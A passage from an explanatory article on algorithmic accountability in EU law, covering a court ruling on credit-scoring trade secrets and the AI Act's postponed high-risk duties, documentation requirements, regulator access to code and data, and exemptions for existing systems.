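The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet claims its method is a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* sums this up as a duty to explain the algorithm but not to publish it.

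This right gives people an explanation of their own case, so it helps reveal direct discrimination and plain mistakes more than indirect discrimination. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with an error on his COMPAS form, could have used such an explanation. A customer who learns that ten more months at her address would have helped still doesn't know whether the rule leads to refusals more often for her ethnic group than for others.

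### What the AI Act asks for, and when

The EU's AI Act asks for both kinds of evidence from providers of "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and for assessing people's credit. These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The new dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms, are:

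- **December 2, 2027** for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment and access to welfare benefits.
- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Providers will have to train and test their systems on data that meet quality criteria, and check those data for biases. They must also write technical documentation that includes the items listed in Annex IV, among them the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, the relevance of its parameters, test results and measures of potentially discriminatory effects. A reader could use the entry on what the system optimises to question a bad label, such as health costs as a measure of need, before seeing any test results. For most Annex III uses, however, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has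 to read the documentation before the system goes into service.

*Article 74* of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a system's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, where they need them for their tasks. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests and checks of the data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Under *Article 77* of the Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a technical test of a system.

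So the Act puts the most direct form of inspection last. That protects trade secrets, but it works poorly for a readable scoring rule, because reading the code for ten minutes might settle questions that thousands of queries can't. The order matters less for a neural network, because the source code describes how the network computes and learns, while its criteria are in the weights.

Testing for indirect discrimination also requires data on who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health. The 2026 amendment lets more organisations, including companies and public bodies that merely use a high-risk system, process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The permission doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

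Many existing systems will be exempt from these duties, either temporarily or permanently. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced a credit model in November 2027 and made no significant design changes might never have to comply. Public authorities must comply even without such changes, and a city that used a welfare model like Rotterdam's would have until August 2, 2030 to do so.
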